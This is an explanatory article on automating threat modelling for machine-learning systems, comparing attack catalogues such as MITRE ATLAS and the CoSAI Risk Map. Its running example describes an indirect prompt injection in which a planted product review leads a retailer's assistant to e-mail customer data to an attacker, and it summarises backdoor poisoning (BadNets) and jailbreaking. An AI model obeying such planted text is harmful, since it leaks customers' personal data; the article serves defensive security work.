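# Automated threat modelling from structured catalogues of attacks on machine-learning systems

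## What threat modelling is and what can be automated

Threat modelling means examining a description of a system to work out how someone could attack it and what to do about that. It produces a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack the system, what they could target, how they could do it and what the effect would be. Microsoft was recommending the practice to all its product teams by 1999, and it is now standard advice for secure software development. Machine learning brought new kinds of attack, and security organisations collect the published ones in attack catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS. These catalogues are structured collections of records, each describing one known kind of attack. A program can compare a catalogue with a machine-readable description of a system and suggest which attacks could apply to it.

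Much current threat modelling follows four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014: what are we building, what can go wrong, what do we do about it, and did we do it well? The wording varies between sources. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) uses "building" in the first question. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) prefers "working on", because "building" can lead a team to reopen the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change. The last question in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* is only whether the job was good enough.

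Catalogue-based automation addresses the question "what can go wrong?". Shostack deliberately kept that question loose so that people without security training could answer it, and to avoid arguments about what counts as a threat. A program with a catalogue has a narrower use, which is to identify which of the catalogued attacks could work on a given system. This is still valuable where there would otherwise be no threat modelling at all. *ThreatForest* (2026), which presents a tool for drafting attack trees for cloud systems, cites industry surveys in which organisations skip threat modelling entirely or do it only for their most critical systems. Manual analysis is slow, and few people can do it.

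### Assets, diagrams and STRIDE

An asset is anything in the system worth protecting. In a machine-learning system, assets include the training data, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the prompt (the text that the application sends to a language model). Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds less tangible assets, such as users' trust in the output, and warns that teams tend to under-protect them. Automated tools tend to miss these assets too, because a system diagram doesn't show something like trust as a component.

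The usual diagram is the data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues in Microsoft's developer magazine, describes its parts. Processes are running programs, and data stores are files and databases. External parties are people and services outside the system's control, and data flows are the arrows between these elements. The analyst then adds trust boundaries, which are lines where data or control passes between parties that the owner trusts to different degrees. An analyst cannot look up threats against an element that is missing from the diagram. In the article's worked example, a system that collects sales figures, the first sketch left out whoever reads the final database.

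STRIDE, Microsoft's method based on such diagrams, takes its name from six categories of threat. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced the categories inside the company, and Hernan and colleagues later linked each one to the security property it violates and the diagram elements it can affect.

| Category | What happens | Property violated | Elements affected |
|---|---|---|---|
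| Spoofing | Someone pretends to be another user or component | Authentication | Processes, external parties |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Someone acts and can later deny it | Non-repudiation | Processes, external parties |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads data without permission | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
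| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unusable | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | Authorisation | Processes |

This table works like a small program that takes a diagram and returns an often long list of possible threats. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a company's system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports with the help of language models. The system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external parties. The table assigns six categories to each process, three to each store and flow, and two to each external party, which makes 60 + 21 + 81 + 4 = 166 combinations for someone to consider.

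Each combination is only a heading, though. An analyst who has never heard of poisoning would learn very little from "Tampering, fine-tuning data". Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI to the company's system. The lists in the STRIDE-based method included several classic machine-learning attacks, but the method did not flag prompt injection on any of the four processes that use a language model. The other two methods listed prompt injection by name and flagged it on all four. The study covered a single system, and the researchers themselves decided which finding counted as which threat. Still, it is plausible that people and programs working from a list find the threats on it and miss others.

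Kohnfelder and Garg also distinguished between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is an undesirable thing that could happen to the system, a vulnerability is the weakness that makes it possible, and an attack is what someone does to exploit that weakness. The distinction matters for matching because catalogues mostly describe attacks in general terms, while a threat model has to list threats to one system. Most of the work in deriving those threats from a catalogue is establishing that the system has the weakness and that the attacker can reach it.

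### What attackers need and what they gain

The reference taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks partly by what the attacker must control or have access to. Five of its families recur in nearly every catalogue, and it describes them roughly as follows.

- Poisoning requires control over part of the training data, or over the model itself before the victim adopts it. The attacker gains a model that misbehaves on cue, for instance whenever a chosen phrase appears, or one that simply works badly.
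- Evasion requires the ability to shape an input to a finished model. The attacker alters the input, often imperceptibly, and gets the wrong prediction they wanted, as when a vision system takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.
- Model extraction can work with nothing more than permission to send queries and read the answers. It yields details of the model's architecture or parameters, which the owner may have paid a great deal to produce.
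- Inference of training data also works through queries. The attacker learns whether a particular record was in the training set, or recovers some of the contents.
- Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. In the direct form the attacker is the user and types the hostile instructions; in the indirect form the attacker plants them in a document or web page that the system will fetch later. The gain ranges from leaked information to actions carried out with the system's own tools.

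*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, classifies attacks differently. It lists eleven types, including inputs that drive up the computing bill and a hardware attack on memory chips. It also separates the environment in which a model trains from the one in which it operates, with data from operation flowing back into training. Tools make a finer distinction by lifecycle stage, which is the phase, such as data collection, training or live use, in which someone uses or attacks an asset.

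All of these are attacks on a machine-learning system. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* separates them from threats that come from such a system, such as phishing e-mails that a model writes for a criminal. An attack on the safeguards against such misuse belongs to both categories.

### A retailer's support assistant

The running example is an invented retailer whose website has an assistant that answers customers' questions. The web front end takes a question, fetches relevant passages from a document store, adds the customer's order details and sends everything to a language model that another company hosts. The retailer has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on past support tickets. The model can also call a tool that sends e-mail.

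| Component | Element in the diagram | Who can influence its contents | Attacks to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web front end | Process | Anyone with a browser | Direct prompt injection; queries for model extraction or training-data inference |
| Hosted language model | External party | The hosting company; the retailer, by fine-tuning | Model poisoning before the retailer adopts it |
| Fine-tuning set of past tickets | Data store | Customers, through the tickets they wrote | Data poisoning; recovery of private details from tickets |
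| Document store: manuals, return rules, public reviews | Data store | Staff; for reviews, anyone | Indirect prompt injection |
| Customer database | Data store | Staff and customers | Disclosure of personal data |
| E-mail tool | Process | The model, when it calls the tool | Sending data out; sending messages in the retailer's name |

Two trust boundaries are obvious, one between the public and the front end and one between the retailer and the hosting company. The third is inside the document store, between the manuals, which staff wrote, and the reviews, which anyone could have written. A diagram that shows the store as a single box leaves this boundary out.

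Suppose an attacker posts a kettle review that tells the assistant to e-mail the customer's home address and recent orders to an outside account. When a customer asks about kettles weeks later, the front end fetches the review and places it in the prompt. The model treats the attacker's text as an instruction and uses the e-mail tool to send the data to the attacker, who needed only the ability to post a review.

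An analyst could file this under tampering, information disclosure or elevation of privilege, but none of those headings would have helped find it. The review entered the store through the proper channel, nobody altered anything without permission, and the e-mail tool worked as intended. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their own method, that clearing each component separately does not prove the whole system safe, because threats often appear only when systems are joined.

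### From catalogue to reviewed threat model

Automated tools differ a good deal, but most of the work falls into five stages.

1. Someone maintains the catalogue. A record for indirect prompt injection might give the kind of asset it targets, the lifecycle stage, and what the attacker must control.
2. The retailer's team supplies the system description, a machine-readable account of the components, the data flows and the trust boundaries. It may be an annotated diagram or a structured file.
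3. The program links the two. It can look up records by asset type, or apply logical rules that chain facts and attack steps into an attack graph, or fetch relevant records and give them to a language model that writes the threats. Each result is a suggestion: a catalogue entry or generated threat that the tool proposes as applying to the system.
4. The program ranks the suggestions, so that the review attack on the e-mail tool comes ahead of something that would take a year's work and gain little.
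5. A person goes through the list, rejects what does not apply and puts the remainder into the threat model.

In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) built and tested ThreatFinderAI, a tool that largely follows this process. The user draws the system using a library of labelled symbols, the program extracts the assets from the drawing and searches catalogues for matching threats, and the user decides which to adopt. The tool also looks up countermeasures and helps experts estimate the remaining risk in money, so it partly addresses the question of what to do about the threats.

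The human stage is hard to remove because the description often omits the deciding fact. For example, the retailer's e-mail tool might be able to write only to the address on file for the logged-in customer. The kettle review then could not make the assistant send data to an outside account, although it could still make it send that customer a misleading message. A developer on the team would know about this restriction, but a program would need someone to have recorded it. Someone would also have to record value judgements, such as which actions the assistant must never take.

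### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how good a list of suggestions is. Precision is the share of the suggestions that do apply to the system. Recall is the share of the applicable threats that the tool suggested. Say that a tool returns 30 suggestions for the support assistant, that 18 of them apply, and that 24 threats apply in all:

precision = 18 / 30 = 60%

recall = 18 / 24 = 75%

Rejecting the 12 wrong suggestions takes the reviewer time. One might be evasion, which a crude tool would suggest for anything labelled "model", even though the assistant has no classifier whose output an attacker would want to change. The 6 missing threats add no work during the review but could do serious harm later. Some may be in the catalogue, in which case the linking failed. Others may not be in any record, and better linking to the same catalogue cannot close this coverage gap.

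A tool can easily raise either recall or precision by lowering the other. If the catalogue held 150 records, including all 24 applicable threats, a tool that suggested every record would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 16%, but it would be no more useful to the retailer than the catalogue itself.

Precision is easier to measure than recall. A competent reviewer reads the 30 suggestions and marks each one. Some marks will be disputed, including over whether direct and indirect prompt injection count as one threat or two, but the list contains everything the reviewer needs to judge. Recall is harder because its denominator is the number of applicable threats, 24 in this example, and in practice nobody has the full list. If six more that the tool had missed were found next year, bringing the total to 30, its recall would turn out to have been 60% rather than 75%.

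Evaluators score tools against a reference threat model, usually one made by experts, which may itself be incomplete. Von der Assen and colleagues did this with a healthcare platform and concede that they cannot prove the experts' model is exhaustive or correct. People also miss threats. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes earlier work by Scandariato and colleagues that measured the precision and recall of STRIDE in an academic setting. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, that work found the method relatively time-consuming and prone to overlooking threats.

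## How published attacks become catalogue records

A research paper describes an attack on the particular systems its authors tested. Before a program can suggest the same attack for another system, someone has to turn the paper into a record that separates the conditions the attack needs from incidental details of the experiment. If that person leaves out a condition, no matching method can check it later.

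### What a record must hold

A usable record covers the asset under attack, the access and knowledge the attacker needs, the lifecycle stage, the effect, the evidence that the attack works, and the countermeasures. The asset, the attacker's needs and the stage largely determine whether the attack applies to a system. The effect and the evidence help rank the attack.

People can manage with free text in these fields, but a program needs fixed values to compare. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, provides such values in its Risk Map catalogue. CoSAI (2025) lists eight lifecycle stages from planning to maintenance, ten kinds of impact and nine levels of access, which range from a cloud provider to an outsider with no direct access. The catalogue has no field for what the attacker must know. The NIST taxonomy has the usual scale for this. White-box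 attackers know the whole model, black-box attackers can only send queries, and grey-box attackers are somewhere in between.

*BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, is a good paper to practise on. They trained a classifier that read US road signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The victim would be someone who pays another party to train a model or downloads a finished one. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because the victim's test images have no sticker.

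| Field | Value for BadNets |
|---|---|
| Asset | The model's weights |
| Access | Control over training, or over the copy the victim downloads; later, a way to put the sticker in front of the model |
| Knowledge | Everything about the model, since the attacker trains it; nothing about the victim's test images |
| Lifecycle stage | Training, with the effect in live use |
| Effect | A wrong output of the attacker's choice whenever the trigger appears |
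| Evidence | Laboratory experiments |
| Countermeasures | Integrity checks on models and data; adversarial testing |

The countermeasures come from CoSAI's *GitHub Issue Templates Guide*, which uses BadNets in a sample entry. One of them, a digital signature, proves that a model has not changed since the supplier signed it, but it does not help if the supplier is the attacker.

The table also doesn't specify whether "image classifier" is a condition of the attack, so whoever encodes the attack must decide before any tool runs. Including the condition lowers recall, because the record will never match the retailer's support assistant, even though someone could train a language model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Without it, the record will match every model in every diagram, which lowers precision.

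Fixed values can also mislead. CoSAI records the minimum access an attacker needs, and for data poisoning it lists the supply chain, privileged users and service providers. But the retailer fine-tunes its model on old support tickets, so an ordinary customer can poison the training data by submitting tickets. A program that filtered on the access field would wrongly exclude data poisoning.

CoSAI assigned values in the stage field according to where a risk enters the system, where it shows up and where defences work best. Prompt injection and evasion can carry the stage "evaluation" as well as "runtime" because teams should test for them before release. A program searching for attacks that happen during evaluation would wrongly return both.

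### Six catalogues compared

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes the AI Exchange. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published its threat landscape for AI in 2020. Isabel Barberá, a privacy specialist, designed the PLOT4AI threat library as a deck of cards.

| Catalogue | Groups its entries by | How a program gets from an entry to a component |
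|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's goal | Someone has to add the link |
| CoSAI Risk Map | The part of the system or lifecycle where the risk arises | Through the countermeasures |
| OWASP AI Exchange | When and how the attacker acts | From prose, diagrams and a decision tree |
| NIST taxonomy | Type of method, lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | By inference, for instance from "control of training data" |
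| ENISA threat landscape | Type of threat, from deliberate abuse to outages | From the affected assets |
| PLOT4AI | Area of concern, such as security or safety | A person answers the question on the card |

Of these, ENISA's landscape comes closest to an asset lookup, since it sorts assets into classes such as data, models and processes and relates threats to them. It is also the oldest and predates the spread of language-model applications. PLOT4AI also covers matters well beyond attacks, such as fairness and legal compliance, and its questions suit a workshop better than software.

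The OWASP AI Exchange has a lot of detail that a program would struggle to extract. The complete guide is 321 pages long and includes a decision tree for choosing relevant threats and a separate diagram for teams that use a ready-made model. Its countermeasures are easier to pick out because they have fixed labels. For example, OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* lists SEGREGATE DATA, which means giving parts of the development environment extra protection. The same list includes federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. This lowers the risk that all the data leaks at once, but OWASP warns that it also gives attackers more places to poison the data. A record that listed federated learning only as a countermeasure would omit this added risk.

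NIST is revising its taxonomy. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft (NIST, 2026) that concentrates on agentic systems, in which models act through tools, and it is taking comments until 18 December. The draft lists Maia Hamin as its author and keeps the title of the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues. It has two indexes, one of them for agentic attacks, so that other documents can cite a single attack precisely, which will help anyone who links catalogues. But it uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the 2025 edition had "AI", so a program that compares words would have to be set up to treat the two terms as equivalent.

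### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The top level consists of tactics, which are the goals an attacker pursues during an attack, such as reconnaissance, initial access or exfiltration (getting data out). Each tactic has techniques, which are ways of reaching the goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques. ATLAS also includes mitigations, which are countermeasures, and case studies, which describe an incident or a security exercise as a sequence of techniques. The data file that MITRE (2026) released in May has 16 tactics and 101 techniques.

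The record for prompt injection, for example, which the website PromptRiskDB reproduces, has the identifier AML.T0051 and belongs to the tactic "Execution". Its description covers direct injection, indirect injection, and injection triggered by a user's action or a system event. The mitigations include logging what the AI system does. The record lists lifecycle stages for the mitigations, showing when a team should apply a defence, but not for the attack, so a threat-modelling program has to infer the attack's stage.

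This record describes the kettle review from the running example quite well, but a program could not find it from the retailer's diagram. "Execution" is an attacker's goal, while a diagram shows components such as web front ends, document stores and e-mail tools, so someone has to link the goal to the components.

MITRE staff made one such connection in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). They divide a system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure, network, computing and storage), the AI platform (application software, AI software and the operating system), the AI model and the AI data. For each threat, they work out which security controls apply in each element. But four elements are too few to separate the parts of the retailer's assistant. *SAFE-AI* defines AI data as data for training and tuning, which covers the old support tickets but not the document store,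 because the model reads the store only in live use. The store would probably fall under "environment", along with the disks and the network.

ATLAS does better on evidence. Since version 5.0.0 of the data, each technique has had a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as follows:

- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
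- **Realized**: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

BadNets alone would justify only the label "feasible". Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users of the ATLAS website can now filter by label.

The label applies to a whole technique, so "realized" on prompt injection does not mean that anyone has attacked a shop through its product reviews. By definition, one real incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "realized", however often it fails, so the label does not measure its success rate. "Feasible" may only mean that nobody has reported an incident yet.

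### The Coalition for Secure AI Risk Map

The Risk Map grew out of Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). Google donated the SAIF data to CoSAI in September 2025 (CoSAI, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). CoSAI's official GitHub repository, "secure-ai-tooling", holds four kinds of entry: components, risks, controls (countermeasures) and personas (roles such as model provider or application developer).

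Each kind of entry has its own file in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values that people and programs can read. A schema for each file defines which fields and values it may contain. CoSAI's *ADR-014* (2026), a record of a design decision, makes these files the authoritative source for the project's tables and diagrams. It also notes that outside parties routinely load the files into language models and commercial tools.

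CoSAI's *Adding and Using Frameworks* gives a complete example of a risk. In outline:

```yaml
id: riskModelSourceTampering
title: Model Supply Chain Compromise
controls:
  - controlModelAndDataIntegrityManagement
mappings:
  mitre-atlas: [AML.T0010]
  owasp-top10-llm: [LLM05]
lifecycleStage: [data-preparation, model-training, deployment]
actorAccess: [supply-chain]
```

This is much closer to what a matching program needs, but the risk has no field for components. The program has to look up the risk's controls, then the components each control protects. In the same guide, the integrity control covers model storage and model serving, so the program would attach supply-chain compromise to those two components.

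Inferring an attack's location from its defence works only if both belong in the same place, and often they don't. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* records separately where each risk enters the system, where it shows up, and where a team can reduce it. Evasion, for instance, shows up in the model during use, but the defence belongs in training, tuning and evaluation. A program given only the locations of defences would wrongly report evasion in the training pipeline.

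The Risk Map also has seven universal controls, such as red teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses). Some cover every risk and every component. A program has to leave these out, because following them would link everything to everything.

Even with Google's three places, the kettle review is hard to find. The SAIF map shows prompt injection appearing in the model and in the component that handles its input, neither of which is the retailer's document store. To reach the store, a program would have to follow the data flow back from the prompt and then determine that members of the public can write to the store.

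### Who decides what goes in

Anyone can propose a Risk Map entry through a form on GitHub. For a new risk, reviewers expect a title, a short and a long description, a category, the personas it affects and the controls that reduce it. Lifecycle stage, access level and real-world examples are optional, so an entry can pass review without several of the fields that a matching program depends on. According to CoSAI's guide, a common mistake is to link a risk to the wrong kind of ATLAS entry, such as a mitigation instead of a technique.

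ATLAS accepts proposals for techniques, mitigations and case studies. Much of the recent material came from a joint project with 16 organisations, including Microsoft, Siemens and several banks. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS now publishes releases monthly. NIST works more slowly, reviewing the literature and talking to experts before inviting public comment.

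These routes allow different kinds of evidence. Google gives the online leak of Meta's Llama model as a real example of model theft, while CoSAI's sample entry lists BadNets, a laboratory experiment, under the same heading of examples. The Risk Map has no counterpart to MITRE's maturity label, so a program that counts examples will treat the two as equal, even though a person who looks them up will see the difference immediately.

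### Why catalogues disagree

Some disagreement is only about names. CoSAI notes that people may call prompt injection instruction hijacking, prompt hacking or, more broadly, jailbreaking, and that data poisoning is also called "data contamination" and "training data attacks". A list of synonyms can reconcile such names, but it can also erase deliberate distinctions. ATLAS, for example, lists jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) as a separate technique from prompt injection, and a program that merged the two names would lose that distinction.

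Catalogues also link to ATLAS at different levels of detail, which causes more trouble. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has its own list of threats to generative AI, with links to ATLAS. Its entry for prompt injection, *CCC.GenAI.TH01*, links to six ATLAS entries: the technique itself, its direct and indirect forms, prompt crafting, prompt obfuscation and jailbreaking. CoSAI links prompt injection only to the technique itself.

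For data poisoning, the FINOS and CoSAI lists include four ATLAS entries between them but share only one, the poisoning of training data. FINOS's *CCC.GenAI.TH02* also lists the poisoning of a store from which a model fetches documents. CoSAI's 2025 list instead adds the publication of poisoned datasets and the compromise of data in the supply chain. The poisoned document store, which best fits the kettle review, is only in the FINOS list.

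Neither organisation has made an obvious error. ATLAS has no single entry that matches what either means by "data poisoning", so each chose the nearest set of entries. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) treats this lack of interoperability between risk taxonomies as a problem, and offers a further taxonomy with tools to address it.

### A crosswalk from the Risk Map to ATLAS

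A crosswalk is a table of correspondences between two catalogues. A program that has found a risk in one catalogue can use it to look up the evidence and countermeasures in the other. CoSAI mapped the Risk Map's original 15 risks to ATLAS version 5.0.1 and described the crosswalk as a best effort without MITRE's endorsement. The main correspondences are below, with the mismatches added.

| Risk Map | ATLAS | What does not line up |
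|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection | ATLAS separates the direct and indirect forms |
| Model evasion | Evade AI Model; Craft Adversarial Data | The second is preparation for the first |
| Data poisoning | Poison Training Data; Publish Poisoned Datasets; the data part of AI Supply Chain Compromise | These are alternative routes, which can overlap |
| Denial of service | Denial of AI Service; Cost Harvesting | One stops the service, the other runs up the bill |
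| Sensitive data disclosure | Exfiltration via AI Inference API, with two of its sub-techniques | The parent technique also covers copying the model |
| Model exfiltration | Extract AI Model; Exfiltration via Cyber Means; theft of intellectual property | Two are methods and one is the resulting loss |
| Unauthorised training data; excessive data handling; inferred sensitive data; insecure model output | None | CoSAI regards these as policy matters more than attacks |

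The entries in the middle column are sometimes successive steps and sometimes alternatives. An attacker who wants to evade a model needs both techniques, first crafting the input and then using it, but one who wants to poison data needs only one of the routes. The crosswalk stores both cases as a plain list, so a program that builds attack paths from it cannot distinguish required steps from alternatives.

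The row on model exfiltration contains a more serious mismatch. Google defines exfiltration as stealing the model's files from storage or from the servers that run it, and the remedy is to harden those systems. Copying a model by sending it many queries is a separate risk, reverse engineering, and the remedy is to limit the rate of queries. ATLAS's Extract AI Model refers to copying through queries, but CoSAI's crosswalk lists it under exfiltration. Suppose a program correctly finds that someone could copy the retailer's fine-tuned model through the web front end. If it used the crosswalk to look up countermeasures, it would recommend hardening the hosting company's servers, when the retailer should be limiting queries on its own website.

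In the row above, CoSAI's entry for sensitive data disclosure uses a wildcard that stands for every sub-technique of Exfiltration via AI Inference API. A program that expanded the wildcard would also wrongly file model extraction under disclosure of personal data.

Some ATLAS techniques, such as Active Scanning and Search Open Technical Databases, also match none of the Risk Map's 15 risks, since attackers use them for reconnaissance, which does no harm by itself. A program that started from the Risk Map would never suggest these techniques, though they can matter to a defender who wants to notice an attack early.

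Crosswalks also go out of date. CoSAI's *Frameworks*, the file that records which outside catalogues the Risk Map refers to, lists ATLAS 5.0.1 from October 2025, but MITRE released a newer version in May 2026. MITRE also added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October (*Updates*, 2026), so a program that reads both catalogues may now find the same attack twice.

Identifiers can change meaning between editions. The sample risk in CoSAI's guide links supply-chain compromise to LLM05 in OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications, which was the right number in an earlier edition. In the 2025 edition, which CoSAI's file lists as current, supply-chain risk is LLM03 and LLM05 is improper handling of a model's output. A validator that checks only whether the identifier exists would accept the link, so a crosswalk needs to store the edition with every identifier.

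## Describing the system in a form a program can read

A matching program can use only what the system's description contains, so the team has to decide what to write down and in what form.

### What to record

For each component and each data flow, the description should give the type, the owner, the data and its sensitivity, the lifecycle stage, and any trust boundary the data crosses. The type and the stage determine which catalogue records the program considers. The data and its sensitivity indicate how much harm an attack could do, and the owner is the party who could fix a weakness. An attacker might get in where data crosses a trust boundary. It also helps to record where each component runs. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that a system's exposure depends on whether training and use take place centrally or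 across many machines.

Part of the support assistant might look like this:

```yaml
components:
  - id: past-tickets
    type: training data
    owner: retailer
    written-by: [customers, staff]
    sensitivity: personal
    stage: fine-tuning
  - id: reviews
    type: retrieval store
    owner: retailer
    written-by: [public]
    sensitivity: public
    stage: live use
  - id: assistant-model
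    type: language model
    owner: hosting company
    fine-tuned: yes
    stage: [fine-tuning, live use]
flows:
  - from: past-tickets
    to: assistant-model
    carries: ticket text
    sensitivity: personal
    stage: fine-tuning
    crosses: retailer / hosting company
  - from: reviews
    to: front-end
    carries: review text
    sensitivity: public
    stage: live use
    crosses: public / retailer
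```

The manuals would have their own entry because staff write them, and this makes the boundary inside the document store visible. The extra "written-by" field records who can write the data, who may not be its owner. The retailer owns the reviews, for example, but anyone can write one. With this field, a program can follow an attacker's text from the reviews to the front end, then to the model and the e-mail tool. The notation matters less than the content. Logic-based tools write the same facts as predicates, for example, and PriMod4AI, which is built on a language model, uses a record for each flow.

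An empty field could mean either "none" or "nobody checked". In its guidance on software inventories for AI, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) asks authors to state when they do not know a model's version. The same rule would suit every field in the listing. A program could then turn each "unknown" into a question for the team.

### Adding machine-learning assets to a data-flow diagram

An ordinary data-flow diagram has no symbol for a model, so the analyst has to draw it as one of the existing element types. Under STRIDE, that choice determines which threats the analyst considers. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), worked through the choice for a healthcare system. Sensors measure a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, and a phone app sends the readings to a medical institution. Staff there use a model developed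 by the institution to help them make decisions.

The diagram has 2 external parties, 10 processes, 2 data stores and 25 data flows. Four processes belong to the machine-learning lifecycle: data engineering (cleaning and labelling the data), model training, model tuning and performance monitoring. One data store is the model registry, which holds the models and their version histories.

Some earlier studies drew the model as an external party. STRIDE considers only spoofing and repudiation for external parties, so analysts using it would not be prompted to consider whether someone could replace or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi's version of the STRIDE table lists tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service for a data store. Applying these to the model, they found that an attacker could swap it for a malicious one (tampering) or steal it (information disclosure).

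This choice leaves out two kinds of threat, spoofing and elevation of privilege. On the diagram, the registry also answers requests for predictions, which is really the work of a running program. Both threats would have come up if the diagram had shown that program as a separate process.

The diagram has six zones separated by trust boundaries, three of them for machine-learning assets. Labelled data crosses a boundary on its way to training, because different teams may handle it and an attacker would have good reason to alter it. The trained model stays inside one zone on its way to tuning, so Jaal and Bahsi did not examine that flow. They identified 18 threats to the machine-learning assets, of which 8 were attacks on machine learning and 10 were conventional. An attacker could combine the two kinds, for example by eavesdropping on queries and predictions to build a copy of the model, then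 using the copy to find inputs that fool the original.

Four experts from the researchers' professional networks reviewed the results. They agreed that the diagram made sense and that the threats were relevant, but two said threats from insiders were missing. The boundaries may partly explain this gap, because the method skips the flow where a rogue employee on the model development team could alter the trained model before tuning. The experts' approval is better evidence of precision than of recall, since they had no complete list of threats to compare with.

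The study does not cover externally hosted models, such as the one the retailer's assistant uses. If the retailer draws this model only as an external party, a STRIDE tool will again check only for spoofing and repudiation. The fine-tuned model therefore needs its own entry, as in the listing, even though another company hosts it.

### Diagrams, pictures and source code

The simplest way to get a typed description is to have people draw the system with typed symbols, as users of ThreatFinderAI do. But many teams have only a picture, perhaps in a slide or scanned document, and a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) has to interpret it.

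These models are better at finding boxes than arrows. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 1,200 computer-generated diagrams of food webs, circuits, workflows and other subjects. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% on components but 81.1% on the connections between them. Its score for connections was 94.4% on simple diagrams and 76.8% on difficult ones. A small model that the researchers trained for the task scored 91.6% overall, but it did worse than GPT-5.6 on real diagrams from another collection. Newer general models may well do better. A missing arrow matters in threat modelling because it can break an attack path even when every component is present. Without the arrow from the reviews to the front end, for example, a program could not trace the kettle review to the model.

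Models also make mistakes when reading software architecture diagrams. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (Ouyang, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, many of them small, on 2,431 questions about 154 diagrams. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 70% correctly. On questions that asked for a list of elements, its precision was 87% and its recall 76%, so it left out correct elements more often than it included wrong ones. Counting the elements inside a drawn boundary was among the hardest tasks for all the models, yet a threat-modelling program needs to know what lies inside each boundary to work out which flows cross it.

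The original drawing file, if it still exists, is usually a better source than the picture. *Overcoming Vision Language Model Challenges in Diagram Understanding* (2025) proposes using the file after finding that models hallucinated when they read images, although its experiments were preliminary and used one system design diagram. A drawing file can also mislead if the person who drew the diagram placed an arrow near a box without attaching it.

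*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a picture of an AI agent's architecture and returns a list of threats. The tool adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Three vision-language models examine the picture separately and report threats for each component. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, merges their reports into one threat model.

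The researchers used about 1,200 automatically generated records to train and test the vision-language models. Each contained a diagram in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, with labelled components, threats and countermeasures. Two thirds of the records were for training, a sixth for validation and a sixth, about 200, for testing. The researchers report neither precision nor recall for the test set, only training curves and a few examples. In one example, a Llama model found only prompt injection before training, but afterwards also found context poisoning (planting false information in what the agent reads or remembers) and unsafe use of tools. The curves show signs of overfitting, with errors up to three times as large on the validation records as on the training records. The examples make it plausible that training helped the models name more kinds of threat, but we don't know what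 share of those threats apply or how many threats the models missed.

ASTRIDE's design also makes omissions hard to notice. The vision-language models identify threats directly from the picture, so a reviewer gets no separate list of components to check. The merging model receives the three reports but not the picture, so it cannot restore a component that all three models overlooked.

Source code is another starting point. ThreatForest, for example, scans a project's repository. *Generating Software Architecture Description from Source Code* (2025) combines conventional reverse engineering, done by a person, with a language model that picks out the core components and diagrams their behaviour. Some components had too much code for the model to take in at once, and the more complex diagrams sometimes contained logical errors. Code is also useful for finding models. *A Survey on Mapping Digital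 Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a dataset that lists the libraries, pre-trained models and custom modules in 55,997 repositories that use PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

Even perfect code analysis could miss parts of the support assistant. The code would show that the front end calls a hosted model and that the model can call an e-mail tool. But if an employee fine-tuned the model by uploading old tickets through the hosting company's website, the repository might contain no record of the fine-tuning.

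### Bills of materials

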